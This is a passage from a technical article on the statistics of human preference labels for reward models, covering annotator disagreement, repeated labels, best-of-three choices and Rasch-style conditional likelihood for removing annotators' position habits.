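because the three probabilities add up to 1. Averaging over annotators gives $(1+\mu)/2$. Neither $V$ nor $\alpha$ appears in this formula. If every label comes from a different person, each one is another toss of the same coin, and more tosses only measure $\mu$ more precisely.

For example, if 70% of annotators choose the first response, then $\mu = 0.4$. This could happen because every annotator has a 70% chance of choosing it. It could also happen because 70% of them always choose it and 30% never do, in which case $V = 0.84$. Or 40% may always prefer it while the other 60% have no preference, and half of that 60% happen to choose it.

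Saravanan and colleagues prove exactly which combinations are possible for a given $\mu$:

$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad V \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

The limits hold because an annotator who sometimes has no preference can't lean all the way to either side. Any combination within the limits is possible, because mixing a population of identical people with a population of extremists in the right proportion gives the required $V$. The limits are narrow for lopsided comparisons. If 99% choose the first response, $\alpha$ is at most 0.02 and $V$ at most 0.04, so the ambiguity matters mainly when the vote is close.

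Asking several people about the same comparison doesn't reveal whether the population is split into two camps or made up of unsure people. Two different annotators disagree with probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$, which depends only on $\mu$, so the agreement rates that dataset builders often publish can't distinguish the two cases. No other statistic computed from anonymous forced choices can either. For any rule that uses them to decide between the two cases, the error probabilities in the two cases sum to 1, the same as for a coin toss.

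It is optimistic to assume that people without a preference choose as if by a fair coin. If they tend to click the response on the left, the share of choices depends on both $\mu$ and $\alpha$, and the labels no longer determine even the direction of the average preference.

### A second answer from the same person

Now suppose that each annotator answers the same comparison twice. Code the answers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ as +1 for the first response and −1 for the second. For a given annotator, each answer has mean $m_s$. If the two answers are otherwise independent, their product has mean $m_s^2$, so across the population

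$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = \mathbb{E}_s[m_s^2] - \mu^2 = V.$$

The covariance of a person's two answers is the persistent disagreement. One can also compute it from disagreement rates. Two answers coded as ±1 differ with probability $(1 - \mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2])/2$, which gives

$$D_{\text{between}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{within}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-V}{2}, \qquad V = 2\,(D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}}),$$

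where $D_{\text{between}}$ is how often two different people disagree and $D_{\text{within}}$ is how often people disagree with themselves. This gives the following rates for the three situations:

| | Everyone unsure | Two camps | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the first response | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two people disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One person gives two different answers | 50% | 0% | 50% |
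| Persistent disagreement $V$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Click "no preference" when the form allows it | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Repeated labels pick out the two camps, but they can't separate people who are unsure from people who have no preference.

In practice, annotators in each camp are rarely so certain. Suppose the reward difference is 2 for half the annotators and −2 for the other half. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first half choose the first response 88% of the time and the second half choose it 12% of the time. An annotator who labels the same comparison twice then gives different answers 21% of the time, while two annotators chosen at random disagree 50% of the time, so $V = 2 \times (0.50 - 0.21) = 0.58$.

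$V$ measures differences in choice probabilities, not in rewards. Reward differences of ±5 give $V = 0.97$, and differences of ±100 give a value indistinguishable from 1. Repeated labels can therefore show that two camps exist, but they reveal little about how much either camp cares once both are nearly certain of their choices. Saravanan and colleagues point out that $V$ includes any stable difference between people. Two annotators who read the instructions differently would raise it just as much as two who hold different values.

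### Allowing "no preference"

A form with a "no preference" button measures $\alpha$ directly, as the share of people who click it. The average direction is the share choosing the first response minus the share choosing the second. But the button doesn't reveal $V$, because one answer from each person doesn't show whether they would give it again. Determining all three quantities requires both the button and repeated labels.

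Saravanan and colleagues simulated a developer who uses estimates of $V$ and $\alpha$ to choose between treating disagreement as noise, personalising the responses, and asking a further question. With forced choices alone, the developer did about as well as guessing. Adding either repeats or the button let the developer get some of the decisions right, and adding both let the developer get them all right. They generated the data from the model's assumptions, so the simulation checks the algebra but provides no evidence about human annotators.

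Annotators who choose "no preference" may find two answers equally good, refuse to judge them, or feel that they can't be compared, and $\alpha$ doesn't distinguish these cases. Some training methods need only the label, not the reason behind it. *TODO* (2024), for instance, extends the Bradley-Terry model to include ties, so that developers can train on tied pairs instead of discarding them.

The button might also change how annotators answer, since they can press it to get through a hard comparison quickly. A developer can check by showing the button to only some annotators. Suppose 50% of those with the button choose the first response, 20% choose the second and 30% have no preference. Then $\mu = 0.3$, and 65% of the annotators without the button should choose the first response. If 75% do, either the button has changed the answers or people without a preference don't choose at random.

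### The average reward remains out of reach

A small example shows why anonymous pairs can't rank responses by average reward. Suppose 20% of annotators choose the first response 90% of the time, and the other 80% choose it 40% of the time. Overall, it wins

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 50\%$$

of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward differences are the log-odds, 2.197 and −0.405, so the average is

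$$0.2 \times 2.197 - 0.8 \times 0.405 = +0.115.$$

Swapping the two responses gives a second population, in which the first response still wins 50% of the time but has an average reward 0.115 lower than the second's. The labels have the same distribution in both populations, so no method can determine which response has the higher average reward, however many labels it uses. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound on distortion uses the same idea.

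Shirali and colleagues prove a more general result, which covers any continuous formula that turns reward differences into probabilities and rules out even methods that do only slightly better than guessing. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version for annotators who always make the same choice when shown the same pair. The simplest of Shirali and colleagues' three proofs takes any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by a large number $\gamma$, then adds indifferent people until the original population makes up only $1/\gamma$ of the total. The average reward stays the same. If the average difference is 1 and $\gamma = 100$, 1% of people might have a reward difference of 100 while 99% are indifferent. The better response then wins 50.5% of the time, and this figure approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows.

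Suppose a method could beat guessing after some fixed number of labels, even as $\gamma$ grows and the labels turn into coin tosses. With two responses, it would have to rank the better one first more than half the time, whichever one is better on average. But the coin tosses follow the same distribution in both cases, so the method's probability of ranking a given response first is also the same. The probabilities for the two responses can't add up to more than 1, so they can't both exceed one half, and no such method exists.

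This proof shows less about anonymity than it seems to, because an average can't be estimated reliably when a tiny minority can have unlimited rewards. If only one person in a million cares, a study of 1,000 people will almost certainly miss them, even if it records everyone's name and asks each person a hundred questions. The 20/80 example shows more about anonymity. Its rewards are modest and it allows unlimited labels, so the problem comes from the missing identities.

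Two answers per person wouldn't solve it either. In both versions of the 20/80 example, $\mu = 0$, $V = 0.16$ and $\alpha = 0$, so even a developer who knows all three of Saravanan and colleagues' quantities can't rank the responses. A third answer would help, because annotators would choose the first response three times in a row 19.7% of the time in the original population and 17.3% after the swap. Each additional answer per person reveals one more moment of the distribution of choice probabilities (the mean, then the variance, then the skewness and so on). The average log-odds depends on the whole distribution, so any fixed number of answers leaves some populations ambiguous. A few answers per person can still bring an estimate closer to the average reward.

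### Choosing the best of three

Developers can also learn which tastes go together by asking each annotator to pick the best of three responses, even if each person answers only once.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) treats a person's rewards for all the responses as one draw from a multivariate Gaussian distribution. Its covariance matrix records, for example, whether people who like one response tend to like another. The paper proves that pairwise comparisons cannot determine this matrix when there are three or more responses. For instance, if all the responses have the same average reward, every pair splits 50/50, whatever the correlations are.

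Suppose A and B are religious replies to someone who is grieving, C is a secular reply, and all three have the same average reward. If people's rewards for them are unrelated, each reply is the best of the three for a third of people. If everyone values A and B almost identically, C wins half the time, and A and B split the other half. All the pairs still split evenly in both cases. If the rewards have equal variances, A and B have correlation $\rho$, and C is independent of both, then C's share is

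$$P(\text{C is best}) = \frac14 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1+\rho}{2}\right).$$

If 43% of annotators choose C, the correlation between A and B is about 0.8.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, for any number of responses, best-of-three choices determine all the means and covariances of the rewards, except for the overall scale and any amount that a person adds to all their rewards. Neither of these can be inferred from choices.

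The correlations can be used to predict one of a person's choices from others. To test this, the team gave their models a user's ranking of four items and had them predict which of two other items the user would prefer. On one set of simulated users with strong correlations and equal averages, a Gaussian model was right 79% of the time when trained on best-of-three choices, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, when trained on pairs.

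The improvement on real ratings of films, jokes and sushi was much smaller. Training on best-of-three choices instead of pairs raised accuracy by one to four points in most of the tests. But a standard choice model with no correlations did almost as well. On the sushi data in which everyone ranked every item, it scored 66% and the best-of-three model scored 68%. On most of the film data, the two tied. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to large differences in average popularity, which make many choices predictable without knowing anything about the individual.

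Correlations affected the choice of a menu more clearly. The standard model recommended two kinds of tuna for a two-item sushi menu. The best-of-three model replaced one of them with sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to people who don't care for tuna. More people then found their favourite on the menu. A developer who wants to offer users a few varied responses faces the same problem.

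### Identifying types of annotator

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask when labels are enough to determine the full distribution of tastes. They give each annotator personal feature weights $\eta_s$. If half the annotators have weights $\eta$ and the other half have $-\eta$, the labels for every pair split 50/50, whatever $\eta$ is. One anonymous labeled pair per person therefore can't always determine the distribution, even with infinitely many people.

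Best-of-three choices can. Take three responses whose only feature has the values 1, 0 and −1, and two equal camps with weights of $w$ and $-w$. The middle response is nobody's favourite, so its share falls as the camps' preferences get stronger:

| Strength $w$ | Each pair | Share choosing the middle response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/50 | 33% |
| 1 | 50/50 | 24% |
| 2 | 50/50 | 12% |

A series expansion explains the difference. For a pair with a small feature difference $d$, write $u_s = \eta_s^\top d$. The share choosing the first response is

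$$\mathbb{E}_s[\sigma(u_s)] = \frac12 + \frac{\mathbb{E}_s[u_s]}{4} - \frac{\mathbb{E}_s[u_s^3]}{48} + \cdots$$

The series has no squared term, and the squared term is what would measure how far tastes spread. If a third response has the same features as the second, the share choosing the first becomes

$$\frac13 + \frac{2}{9}\,\mathbb{E}_s[u_s] + \frac{1}{27}\,\mathbb{E}_s[u_s^2] + \cdots,$$

which does include it.

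The first term of the pair series contains the average taste, so under this model anonymous pairs can reveal it if the two responses are similar enough. In the 20/80 example, shrinking the feature difference to a tenth of its size changes the split from 50% to 50.3%, in favour of the response with the higher average reward. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which lets people assign any reward to any response. The approach has limited practical use, because distinguishing 50.3% from 50% takes more than 100,000 labels.

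Chidambaram and colleagues take their positive result from a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari. With infinitely many people, one best-of-three choice from each determines the distribution of weights under three main conditions. Very strong preferences must be rare enough that the distribution's moments determine it. The features of the responses must vary freely in every direction, including by small amounts. The responses that people see must not depend on their tastes. This last condition would fail if annotators chose their own topics, or if the responses came from a chatbot that had already adapted to each user.

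The theorem also assumes that an annotator's momentary errors are independent across responses, so any correlation between the appeal of A and B must come from taste. But someone might be in the mood for a religious reply today and a secular one tomorrow. A population of such people could produce the same best-of-three choices as two groups with fixed preferences. A developer would still have to ask the same people again to tell the two cases apart.

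Another option is to collect many different pairs from each annotator. Chidambaram and colleagues show that one can solve for the weight a person gives each feature if the pairs vary in as many independent directions as there are features. This requires the person's choice probability for each pair, but a label records only one choice. The median annotator in the Community Alignment dataset also supplied only 67 comparisons, far fewer than the 4,096 features of a reward model built on LLaMA 7B. Methods that fit personal rewards therefore have to use data from other annotators as well.

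The team tested best-of-three choices on simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user chose once between phrases such as "act wild and crazy", and an algorithm sorted the users into types and trained a language model for each type. The table gives the accuracy of the best of these models for each personality:

| Training data | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
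|---|---|---|---|
| One choice between two phrases | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| One choice among three phrases | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Larger dataset with known personalities | 76% | 77% | 71% |

The third phrase helped with the opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to the models trained with known personalities remained. The theory's guarantee assumes infinitely many users, so a realistic dataset may not be enough. Chidambaram and colleagues also overstate their case when they call pairs fundamentally insufficient regardless of dataset size, since their own result shows that pairs can be sufficient when each person labels many of them.

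Community Alignment records choices among four responses, which is the kind of data these theorems require. An analyst who splits those choices into pairs and fits a pooled model does not use this advantage.

### When people remember their answers

The formula for persistent disagreement assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know their lean. This is doubtful, because people may recognise a comparison and repeat what they said before. Suppose that they do so with probability $c$ and otherwise answer afresh. The covariance is then

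$$(1-c)\,V + c\,(1-\mu^2)$$

instead of $V$. If everyone is unsure and $c = 0.4$, people contradict themselves only 30% of the time and the covariance is 0.4, although the true $V$ is zero. If everyone remembers, a population of unsure people looks exactly like two camps. Saravanan and colleagues' simulated annotators had no memory, so their tests couldn't detect this problem.

Waiting longer between the two questions should reduce the effect of memory, but it also gives people time to change their minds. If a tenth of the people in two fully certain camps switch sides, the estimate of $V$ falls from 1 to 0.8. A developer could test whether self-agreement falls as the delay grows, but a fall could come from either forgetting or preference drift.

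Answering habits cause a similar error that is easier to fix. If half the annotators always click the left-hand response and half always click the right-hand one, repeating the comparison in the same order gives $V = 1$, even though no annotator has read the responses. Randomising the order separately each time the comparison is shown brings the estimate to zero.

Shirali and colleagues suggest a way to avoid showing annotators the same comparison twice. They train a model to jointly predict one person's answers to two different comparisons, then query it as if the same comparison had come up twice. The annotators have no earlier answer to remember, but the model has to extrapolate from different comparisons to identical ones. The method needs annotator IDs, so it can't be used on HH.

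## Removing annotator effects with a conditional likelihood

An analyst who knows which labels came from the same annotator can remove some differences between annotators without estimating them. The method suits answering habits, such as picking whichever response comes first. A variant also works for tastes but needs unusual data.

The idea comes from educational testing. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch wanted to measure how hard exam questions were, regardless of the pupils' ability. Ability was a nuisance parameter, meaning that it affected every answer but wasn't what he wanted to measure. So he looked at which questions pupils got right, given how many they got right. *Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects* (Dano, Honoré and Weidner, 2025) reviews the later work, including Erling Andersen's in 1970 and Gary Chamberlain's, which brought the method to economics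 in 1980.

In Rasch's model, a pupil's total score is a sufficient statistic for ability. This means that once we know the total, the probability that the pupil got a particular set of questions right doesn't depend on ability. That probability is the conditional likelihood. For an annotator with a position habit, the corresponding total is the number of times they picked the response shown first.

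### Two labels from one annotator

Let an annotator with habit $h_s$ judge two comparisons, and let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the reward of the first-shown response minus that of the second-shown one in each. The annotator picks the first response with probability $\sigma(\Delta_1 + h_s)$ in comparison 1 and $\sigma(\Delta_2 + h_s)$ in comparison 2. If the two answers are otherwise independent, the annotator can make exactly one "first" pick in two ways, with probabilities

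$$P(\text{first, second}) = \frac{e^{\Delta_1 + h_s}}{D}, \qquad P(\text{second, first}) = \frac{e^{\Delta_2 + h_s}}{D},$$

where $D = (1+e^{\Delta_1+h_s})(1+e^{\Delta_2+h_s})$. Both contain the factor $e^{h_s}/D$, which cancels when we divide one by their sum:

$$P(\text{it was comparison 1} \mid \text{exactly one "first" pick}) = \frac{e^{\Delta_1}}{e^{\Delta_1}+e^{\Delta_2}} = \sigma(\Delta_1 - \Delta_2).$$

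The habit has gone, and nothing had to be assumed about its size or how it varies between people. With reward differences of 1 and 0.2, the answer is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$ for everyone:

| Habit $h_s$ | Picks first in comparison 1 | Picks first in comparison 2 | Exactly one "first" pick | Of these, it was comparison 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 14% | 33% | 69% |
| 0 | 73% | 55% | 48% | 69% |
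| 2 | 95% | 90% | 14% | 69% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 98.5% | 2% | 69% |

The drawback is that annotators who pick the same position both times contribute nothing, and a strong habit makes this more likely. With a habit of 2, only about 14% of pairs of labels are informative, compared with 48% for someone with no habit (fourth column).

With $m$ labels from one annotator, write $c_t = 1$ if they picked the first response in comparison $t$ and $c_t = 0$ otherwise. Given a total of $k$ "first" picks, the conditional likelihood is

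$$P(c_1,\dots,c_m \mid k) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_t c_t \Delta_t\big)}{\sum_{d} \exp\big(\sum_t d_t \Delta_t\big)},$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over every way $d$ of placing $k$ "first" picks among the $m$ comparisons. For three comparisons with reward differences of 1, 0.2 and −0.5 and a single "first" pick, the probabilities that it fell on each are 60%, 27% and 13%. An annotator with 67 labels and 33 "first" picks has about $10^{19}$ possible patterns, but a recursion that adds one comparison at a time computes the sum in roughly two thousand steps.

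The two-label version is easy to add to the code for training a reward model. Suppose the first response won comparison 1 and the second won comparison 2. Then $\Delta_1$ and $-\Delta_2$ are both a winner's reward minus a loser's, so the log-likelihood is

$$\log\sigma(\Delta_1-\Delta_2) = \log\sigma\Big(\big[r(y_{w,1}) - r(y_{l,1})\big] + \big[r(y_{w,2}) - r(y_{l,2})\big]\Big).$$

Ordinary training applies $\log\sigma$ to each of these margins separately. The conditional likelihood applies $\log\sigma$ to their sum, and uses only pairs of labels whose winners were in different positions. The dataset therefore must record each label's annotator and the on-screen order of the responses.

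### One pair in both orders

A developer can also show someone the same two responses, A and B, twice, and swap their positions the second time. If A's reward is higher than B's by $\Delta$, then $\Delta_1 = \Delta$ and $\Delta_2 = -\Delta$. Exactly one "first" pick now means that the annotator chose the same response both times, and

$$P(\text{A both times} \mid \text{same response both times}) = \sigma(2\Delta).$$

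For $\Delta = 1$ this is 88%. An annotator with a habit of 2 chooses the same response in both orders only 29% of the time, but chooses A in 88% of those cases. The log-odds of that share is about 2, which the analyst halves to recover the reward difference.

As with other repeated labels, annotators' memory of their earlier choice distorts the estimate. Suppose the true reward difference is 1 and an annotator with no habit repeats their earlier choice. They pick A both times in 73% of cases, and the formula gives a reward difference of 0.5. Using two unrelated comparisons avoids the problem.

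### Why estimating every habit can fail

Estimating each annotator's habit together with the reward, instead of removing it, doubles the estimated reward differences when each annotator gives two labels, however many annotators there are.

To see why, take an annotator who picked the first response in comparison 1 and the second in comparison 2. These labels add $\log\sigma(\Delta_1+h_s) + \log\sigma(-\Delta_2-h_s)$ to the log-likelihood. Setting the derivative with respect to $h_s$ to zero gives

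$$\sigma(\Delta_1+h_s) + \sigma(\Delta_2+h_s) = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat h_s = -\frac{\Delta_1+\Delta_2}{2}.$$

Substituting this habit makes the two terms equal, and their sum is $2\log\sigma\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)\big)$. The joint fit therefore uses $\sigma\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)\big)$ as the chance that the single "first" pick was on comparison 1, when the true chance is $\sigma(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)$. In the running example, the true share is 69%, which has log-odds of 0.8. The joint fit can match this share only if *half* the difference equals 0.8, so its estimate of the difference is 1.6. Annotators who picked the same position twice don't correct this, because an infinite habit fits their answers perfectly, whatever the rewards are.

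Doubling every reward keeps the ranking of responses, but in the training objective it has the same effect as halving $\tau$, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The language model would then move further than the labels justify.

Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described this incidental-parameters problem in 1948. Each new annotator adds another unknown, so having more annotators never makes the individual habits easier to estimate. *Indirect Inference for Nonlinear Panel Models with Fixed Effects* (2022) illustrates the problem with Neyman and Scott's example, in which the variance of measurement noise is estimated from a few measurements of each of many people. The natural estimate compares each measurement with that person's average. With two measurements per person, it converges to half the true variance as the number of people grows, because the average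 is calculated from those two measurements and so tends to lie closer to them than the person's true value does.

The bias shrinks as each annotator supplies more labels. *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (Fernández-Val and Weidner, 2017) gives the order of the bias as the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. With one habit parameter per annotator and $m$ labels each, that is about $1/m$. For small reward differences, a first-order expansion gives the exact inflation factor, $m/(m-1)$. This factor is 2 for two labels, 1.25 for five, 1.05 for twenty, and 1.015 for the 67 labels of the median annotator in Community Alignment.

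Beck (2018), in *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects*, argues that many researchers worry needlessly about the bias from estimating a separate effect for each group. Earlier simulations had found little bias in groups of twenty or more observations, and the bias disappears if a dataset grows by adding observations to a fixed set of groups. Anthropic's HH data looks like this case, with 115 annotators who averaged about 1,470 comparisons each. Estimating an effect for each annotator would add little bias if the public files linked labels to people. In PRISM the median is 19 comparisons, so at least half the annotators fall below that threshold of twenty.

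Beck found the conditional likelihood at least as accurate as the joint fit, even in large groups, because errors in the joint fit's estimates of annotators' habits affect its other estimates. Both methods ignore annotators who always pick the same position. Ordinary linear regression with an intercept for each annotator includes them, but their answers stay the same whatever the rewards, so they pull the estimated effect of rewards towards zero.

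### What conditioning can and cannot remove

Dano and colleagues set out which nuisance parameters this method can remove. The log-odds of picking the first response must have the form

$$\Delta_t + w_t^\top a_s,$$

where $a_s$ is a list of unknown numbers belonging to the annotator and $w_t$ is a list of known numbers describing the comparison. A plain position habit has $w_t = 1$ every time. The sufficient statistic is $\sum_t w_t c_t$, and two patterns of answers with the same value of it have relative probabilities that don't depend on $a_s$.

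Finding two such patterns amounts to giving each label a weight of −1, 0 or 1 so that the weighted sum of the $w_t$ is zero. A linear regression would allow any weights, but a yes-or-no answer can't count twice. For example, an annotator's position habit might grow with the length of the text, at a rate that differs between people. With texts of 100, 200 and 300 words, the weights 1, −2, 1 would cancel both the habit and its growth, but Dano and colleagues rule them out. Adding a fourth text of 400 words makes it possible to cancel both with weights 1, −1, −1, 1. The analyst then compares annotators who picked the first response only for the shortest and longest texts with those who did so only for the middle two. The same method removes a habit that drifts steadily over time. Real lengths such as 103 and 287 words will rarely balance exactly, so the analyst would have to round them.

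The weights 1, −1, −1, 1 also work for two annotators who judge the same two comparisons in the same order. The weights then remove both annotators' habits and both reward differences, leaving the effect of anything that varied across the four labels, such as whether the annotator could see the name of the model that wrote the first response. A developer could measure that effect without fitting a reward.

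Conditioning on the number of "first" picks doesn't remove an annotator's precision $\beta_s$, because precision multiplies the reward difference instead of adding to it. If an annotator picks "first" in exactly one of two comparisons, the probability that it was in comparison 1 is $\sigma\big(\beta_s(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)\big)$, which still contains $\beta_s$. In the running example, this probability is 83% for an annotator with $\beta_s = 2$ and 60% for one with $\beta_s = 0.5$. If the rewards were known, $\sum_t \Delta_t c_t$ would be a sufficient statistic for precision, but the rewards are what we want to estimate.

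Conditioning can also remove differences in taste, but it removes the average taste along with them. If annotators differ in how much they like long responses, $w_t$ could be the difference in length, sorted into a few categories. Conditioning would then remove each person's liking for length, including the part that everyone shares. A developer wants this for screen position, but people may care about length itself, in which case their average liking for it belongs in the average reward. If tastes are completely unknown, with a separate reward for each person and response, no shared reward is left to estimate.

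Some habits don't fit the formula either, such as clicking without reading, which Bugakova and colleagues' annotators sometimes do. If an annotator clicks the first response unread 30% of the time and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model, showing a pair in both orders yields an estimated reward difference of about 2.0 when the true difference is 3.

Whether the habit cancels also depends on the shape of the noise. It doesn't cancel in Thurstone's model, where the noise is Gaussian. Rescaling the running example to that model gives 68% for an annotator with no habit and 73% for one with a habit of 2. That error is small, but more data wouldn't shrink it. Dano and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Chamberlain that, with two observations per person, estimates can converge at the usual statistical rate only if the noise is logistic.

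Conditioning also leaves the annotators' habits unknown. Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021), in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, split the log-likelihood into two parts. The first is for the answers given the sufficient statistic and depends only on the shared parameters. The second is for the statistic itself and also depends on the personal parameters. Rasch's method uses only the first part, so it can't predict how often a given annotator will pick a given response. That hardly matters for training a reward model, but someone auditing annotators would need the second part too. In models where each choice depends on the one before, Aguirregabiria and Carro show that four observations per person can be enough to recover some population averages, though not any individual's habit.

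### Random pairing

Rasch's model has a close link to Bradley-Terry. Give a pupil ability $\zeta$ and two questions difficulties $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and let the pupil answer question $i$ correctly with probability $\sigma(\zeta - \theta_i)$. If the pupil gets exactly one of them wrong, the chance that it was question 1 is

$$\frac{e^{\theta_1}}{e^{\theta_1}+e^{\theta_2}} = \sigma(\theta_1-\theta_2).$$

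This is a Bradley-Terry comparison between the two questions, in which the question that the pupil failed wins. Ability has dropped out.

Yang and Ma (2024), in *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, build an estimator on this:

1. Shuffle each person's answers and split them into pairs, using no answer twice.
2. Discard the pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong.
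3. Treat every remaining pair as a comparison between two questions, and fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Using each answer only once keeps the comparisons independent. Older methods formed every possible pair from a person's answers, which reuses the same answer many times and makes the errors hard to analyse. Full conditional likelihood is known to have numerical problems when people answer different subsets of the questions.

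The theory covers very sparse data. Yang and Ma assume that each of $n$ people answers each question independently with probability $p$, so a question gets about $np$ answers. They require an average of at least two answers per person, and $np$ somewhat larger than $\log^3 n$. The largest error in any question's estimated difficulty is then of order $\sqrt{\log(n)/(np)}$, so quadrupling the number of answers per question roughly halves the error. This rate is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how widely the abilities and difficulties vary.

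Random pairing loses some information because each answer is compared only with its partner. If no annotator has a habit and the reward differences are small, a single random pairing loses half the information in the labels. Conditioning on each annotator's total loses only the equivalent of one label per annotator. Yang and Ma suggest repeating the procedure with new random pairings and averaging the results, which reduced the error in their experiments.

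These guarantees don't carry over directly to reward models, because Yang and Ma estimate a separate difficulty for every question, while a reward model must score responses using features they share. But the pairing still works: an annotator with 67 labels supplies 33 pairs, and the pairs with exactly one "first" pick go into the loss that adds the two margins.

No published reward model seems to use this or any other Rasch-type conditioning. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) comes closest, but it cites Rasch and then estimates the annotator effects instead of conditioning them out. The paper models each PRISM annotator's scores on the 100-point slider as a pooled reward multiplied by a personal factor, plus a personal offset. Estimates based on a few ratings are unreliable, so the method pulls each annotator's factor and offset towards the population average, most strongly for annotators with the least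 informative data. Across 1,394 annotators, this reduced the typical error in predicting held-out scores from 25.5 points to 23.3.

The share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%. Raj proves that this share cannot change as long as the multiples are positive, because stretching and shifting someone's scores doesn't change which response they score higher. The method also leaves the underlying pooled reward unchanged, so it corrects for how people use a rating scale but would not correct a reward that position habits had already distorted.

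### Simpler remedies for answering habits

One reason for the lack of interest may be that a cheaper precaution does much of the job. If the developer randomises the order, an annotator with habit $h_s$ chooses response A with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\Delta+h_s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\Delta-h_s).$$

The pooled choice rate for A exceeds one half whenever A has the higher reward, whatever the habit is, so a habit can't reverse a preference. The pooled model needs no annotator IDs, but it shrinks the estimated reward differences, and by different proportions. With a habit of 2, a reward difference of 1 produces a 61% choice rate, from which the pooled model estimates a difference of 0.45. A difference of 3 produces an 86% choice rate and an estimate of 1.83.

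If the dataset records the order of the responses, the analyst can also add a single habit term shared by all annotators. In HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators chose the second response slightly more often, this term would be about $\log(36.5/41.6) = -0.13$ if the responses in the two positions were equally good on average. A response with a reward advantage of 1 would then win 70% of the time when shown first and 76% when shown second. This effect is small, but a shared term captures only the average habit, and annotators with strong habits in opposite directions could produce the same totals.

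Separate habit terms for each annotator would cover that case, and they are simple to fit when each person supplies twenty or more labels. Conditioning is most useful when many annotators give only a handful of labels each. Measuring how much position habits vary would help in choosing between these methods. If most habits are close to zero, randomising the order is enough.

### Conditioning on agreement

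Rasch's method compares each person's answers only with that person's other answers, so it can't separate an average taste from a personal one. Shirali and colleagues instead condition on agreement between people. They assume the population consists of $U$ equally common types, each with its own reward function, and that one annotator of every type labels each pair. The analyst keeps only the pairs on which all $U$ annotators agree.

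Write $\Delta_u$ for the reward difference of type $u$. The probability that everyone chooses the first response is the product of the $\sigma(\Delta_u)$, and the probability that everyone chooses the second is the product of the $\sigma(-\Delta_u)$. Because $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta) = e^{\Delta}$, dividing one product by the other gives $e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$, and so

$$P(\text{all choose the first} \mid \text{all agree}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big) = \sigma\big(U\bar\Delta\big),$$

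where $\bar\Delta$ is the average reward difference. To recover the average itself, Shirali and colleagues multiply the model's reward difference by $U$ inside the loss. (The last line of their proof drops this factor, but the loss includes it.)

If two annotator types have reward differences of 3 and −1, which average 1, they choose the first response 95.3% and 26.9% of the time, respectively.

| Outcome | Probability |
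|---|---|
| Both choose the first response | 25.6% |
| Both choose the second response | 3.5% |
| They disagree | 70.9% |

The first response wins 88% of the unanimous pairs, which corresponds to log-odds of 2. Half of that is 1, the correct average. The pooled model uses all the labels, of which the first response wins 61%, and estimates 0.45. Conditioning therefore removes the error but discards 71% of the cases.

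These are the same numbers as for the annotator with a habit of 2 who saw one pair in both orders, whose log-odds of choosing A were $1+2=3$ in one order and $1-2=-1$ in the other. In both settings the deviations from the average add up to zero, so they cancel in the product of the odds.

This method requires knowing the annotators' types. If the two labels instead come from people drawn at random from the whole population, each person independently chooses the first response with probability 0.61, so the odds among unanimous pairs are the pooled odds squared. Halving the log-odds then gives 0.45, which is the pooled log-odds. Filtering a dataset for agreement among whichever annotators were available therefore does not help recover the average reward.

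The number of usable pairs also falls quickly as types are added. If every type is equally likely to choose either option, all of them agree in 25% of cases with three types and 0.2% with ten. When types differ in size, the number of labels from each must be proportional to its share of the population. In Aouad and colleagues' example, where 70% of people value an option at +1 and 30% at −5, a developer would need seven annotators from the first group and three from the second. Unlike the pooled model, the method would get the sign of the average value right, but all ten annotators would agree on only about one pair in 10,000.

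### Why the disagreements must go

Shirali and colleagues looked for a loss function that would use the many discarded labels, and proved that none exists within a broad class. Their theorem covers methods such as direct preference optimization, whose loss depends on the two responses only through the probabilities that the language model and its starting point assign to them. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are more than three types of annotator, any such loss that converges to the right language model must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

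Their proof is long, but the case of two types is short and gives the same result. Let the types have reward differences $a$ and $b$ with average $\theta$, so that $b = 2\theta - a$. The four possible outcomes (both choose the first response, both the second, only type 1 the first, only type 2 the first) have probabilities proportional to $e^{2\theta}$, $1$, $e^{a}$ and $e^{2\theta-a}$. Let $g_{11}$, $g_{00}$, $g_{10}$ and $g_{01}$ be the slopes of the loss for those outcomes when the model's reward difference is $\theta$. For the correct answer to minimise the average loss, the average slope there must be zero:

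$$g_{11}\,e^{2\theta} + g_{00} + g_{10}\,e^{a} + g_{01}\,e^{2\theta-a} = 0.$$

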